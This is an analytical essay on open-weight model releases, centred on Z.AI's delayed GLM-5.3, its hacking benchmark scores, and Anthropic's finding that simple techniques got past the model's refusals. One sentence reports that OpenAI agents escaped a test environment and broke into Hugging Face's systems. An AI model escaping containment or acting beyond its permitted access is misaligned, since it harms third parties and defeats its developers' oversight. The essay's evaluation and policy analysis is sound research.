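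Z.AI was more open about one danger. When it launched GLM-5.3, it published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and warned that these abilities could help attackers as well as defenders. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes the hacking scores but no evaluation of refusals and no biology or chemistry results.

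Reflection, an American developer, shows that a company can publish much more. It announced its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. The safety chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes up about 40 pages and covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control, child safety, and pre-deployment tests by outside firms, including Gray Swan and Irregular. Beam is weaker than the best Chinese models, so Reflection had less reason for concern than Moonshot or Z.AI did.

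### Why Z.AI waited for GLM-5.3 but not GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 make an unusually good comparison. They came from Z.AI two months apart and share a base model, so the differences between them come from later training. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 immediately but held back GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking according to Z.AI's own results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
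|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in software | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |

The figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on ExploitBench agree with those from the government evaluation, which is some reason to trust the rest.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. But the company wrote in the model card that hacking ability had grown faster than it expected, and the largest gains were in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. It then announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Selected security partners had access first.

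Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI has worked with Z.AI on a guide to open-weight risk, so he is not an independent source. The delay is better evidence of investment in safety because Z.AI departed from its usual practice when a measured danger increased. Alibaba, by contrast, routinely keeps its Max models closed.

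Other motives could explain the change. A public warning that a model is almost too good at hacking also advertises the model, as critics said of OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. The arrangement resembled Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Z.AI may have wanted to be grouped with Anthropic. Z.AI also gained a little time to sell subscriptions before other hosts could offer the model.

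The delay is weaker evidence because Z.AI announced its length in advance and has not said what finding would have led it to keep the weights. The advance announcement suggests that the schedule mattered at least as much as the results. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that during the wait Z.AI released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. That may have been quite safe, but published hacking scores for Flash would help to show it.

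The two-week delay was probably most useful to defenders. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a service that Z.AI launched alongside GLM-5.3 to scan code for weaknesses. Anthropic has reported that its Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If Z.AI published a similar count for its partners, and how many of those flaws they fixed before the weights came out, outsiders could tell whether the delay helped.

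### Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3

A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.

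Fasano and colleagues criticised GLM-5.3 mainly for its safeguards. Simple techniques got around the model's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time in their simulations, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper substitute for them. In August, GLM-5.3 came within three points of Claude Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $0.68 per task, compared with $2.34 for Opus 5. Anthropic could gain customers if people decide that open models are unsafe or if governments restrict those models.

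The comparison with Claude also favours closed models, because Anthropic can screen requests to its own service. It would be fairer to compare GLM-5.3 with other open-weight models, tested with the same techniques. DeepSeek's V4 Pro also proved easy to trick, so GLM-5.3 may not be unusual.

But the finding about hacking ability does not depend on trusting Anthropic. On September 17, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat these tests.

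The evidence on safeguards reflects worse on Z.AI than the evidence on hacking. The company had said it would use the two weeks partly to strengthen its controls, but simple tricks still worked afterwards. Nobody could expect Z.AI's refusals to survive retraining, but resisting simple tricks is easier, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had come close to doing so for general attacks in July.

### The case for publishing anyway

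Z.AI does not seem to have replied publicly to Anthropic's report. At launch it argued that a model like GLM-5.3 helps defenders find weaknesses earlier and fix them faster. This is plausible, especially for small organisations that can't afford the closed models or don't qualify for restricted programmes such as Glasswing. The difficulty is timing, because an attacker needs only one unpatched system, while defenders have to find weaknesses, fix them and install the fixes everywhere.

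Others have defended open models more generally. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) sets the report within a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, who wants American companies to develop more open models. Huang also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells chips and thousands of companies running their own models would need a lot of them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, gave a non-commercial reason, that open models prevent a few companies from gaining too much power.

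Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied more directly. According to Blanco, Lambert observed that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the overall risk, since attackers rarely disclose their tools, investigators may be unable to identify the model, and serious attacks can take months to discover.

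Closed models have also caused harm. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with strong hacking skills would speed up threats. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in doesn't make GLM-5.3 safer, but it shows that a developer can lose control of a model even when its weights are private.

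### Low investment or a different view of openness

A developer that sincerely believed all these arguments could invest heavily in safety and publish its weights because it expected defenders, researchers and small companies to gain more than criminals. It would be a mistake to treat that release as a sign of carelessness, just as it would be to treat the decision to withhold Qwen3-Max's weights as a sign of caution.

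A belief in openness explains why a company publishes its model's weights, but not why it would do so without a safety evaluation. A company that believes its model will help defenders would want to test it so that it could tell them which kinds of attack to prepare for, and one that believes its model is not very dangerous would have to test it to know whether that was true. Reflection and Thinking Machines both favour open weights, and both had outsiders test their models before release.

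By this standard Z.AI did some of what one would expect. It measured the most worrying ability, published bad news about it and gave defenders a head start, but it published little about its safeguards or about biology. Moonshot's public record is thinner. Its decision to release K3 is almost no evidence that it invests little in safety, particularly since K3 was well behind the frontier in hacking. K3's model card has no safety section, which is somewhat better evidence, though a company can test a model without publishing the results.

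Moonshot's motives were partly commercial too. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes a licence clause that requires hosting businesses to reach an agreement with Moonshot once their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Seven companies were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when Willison wrote, so these agreements could be worth a good deal. Meta later used a similar clause for Muse Spark Open. Developers can thus make money by publishing weights as well as by withholding them.

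### Release choices compared with the AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, offers a check on companies' investment in safety that does not rely mainly on whether they publish weights. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. The overall score is on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

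| Company | Flagship weights in mid-2026 | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 (C+) | C+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 (C) | C+ |
| Meta | Closed since April | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.AI | Open | 0.88 (D-) | F |
| Alibaba | Max models closed | 0.87 (D-) | F |
| xAI | Closed | 0.65 (F) | D- |
| DeepSeek | Open | 0.47 (F) | F |
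| Mistral | Mixed | 0.33 (F) | F |

The six developers that kept their flagships closed average 1.63, and the two that published theirs average about 0.68. Most of this difference comes from the three American companies with the highest scores. The other three closed developers average 0.95, which is not much of a lead with so few companies.

Individual comparisons are more informative, and three of them suggest that keeping weights private is not a good sign of investment in safety. Alibaba sold its largest models as a service and Z.AI released its flagship's weights, yet their scores are almost the same. xAI kept its leading models closed and scored below Z.AI. Mistral came last, despite having withheld several flagships.

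Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the edition after its move to closed flagships. The institute praised it for a more detailed safety framework and for rewarding people who report serious flaws. A company can do both without keeping its weights private.

The index is an imperfect check, partly because its grades depend somewhat on release choices. One indicator concerns protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, which is much harder for a company that publishes its weights. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four companies with the lowest scores, did not answer the institute's survey. They may do less for safety or only be less willing to describe what they do.

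The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, and it did not rate Moonshot. Z.AI's failing grade for risk assessment therefore does not reflect its decision to delay GLM-5.3. A later edition could credit Z.AI for the delay, but the reviewers would also have to consider how easily Fasano and colleagues got around the safeguards.
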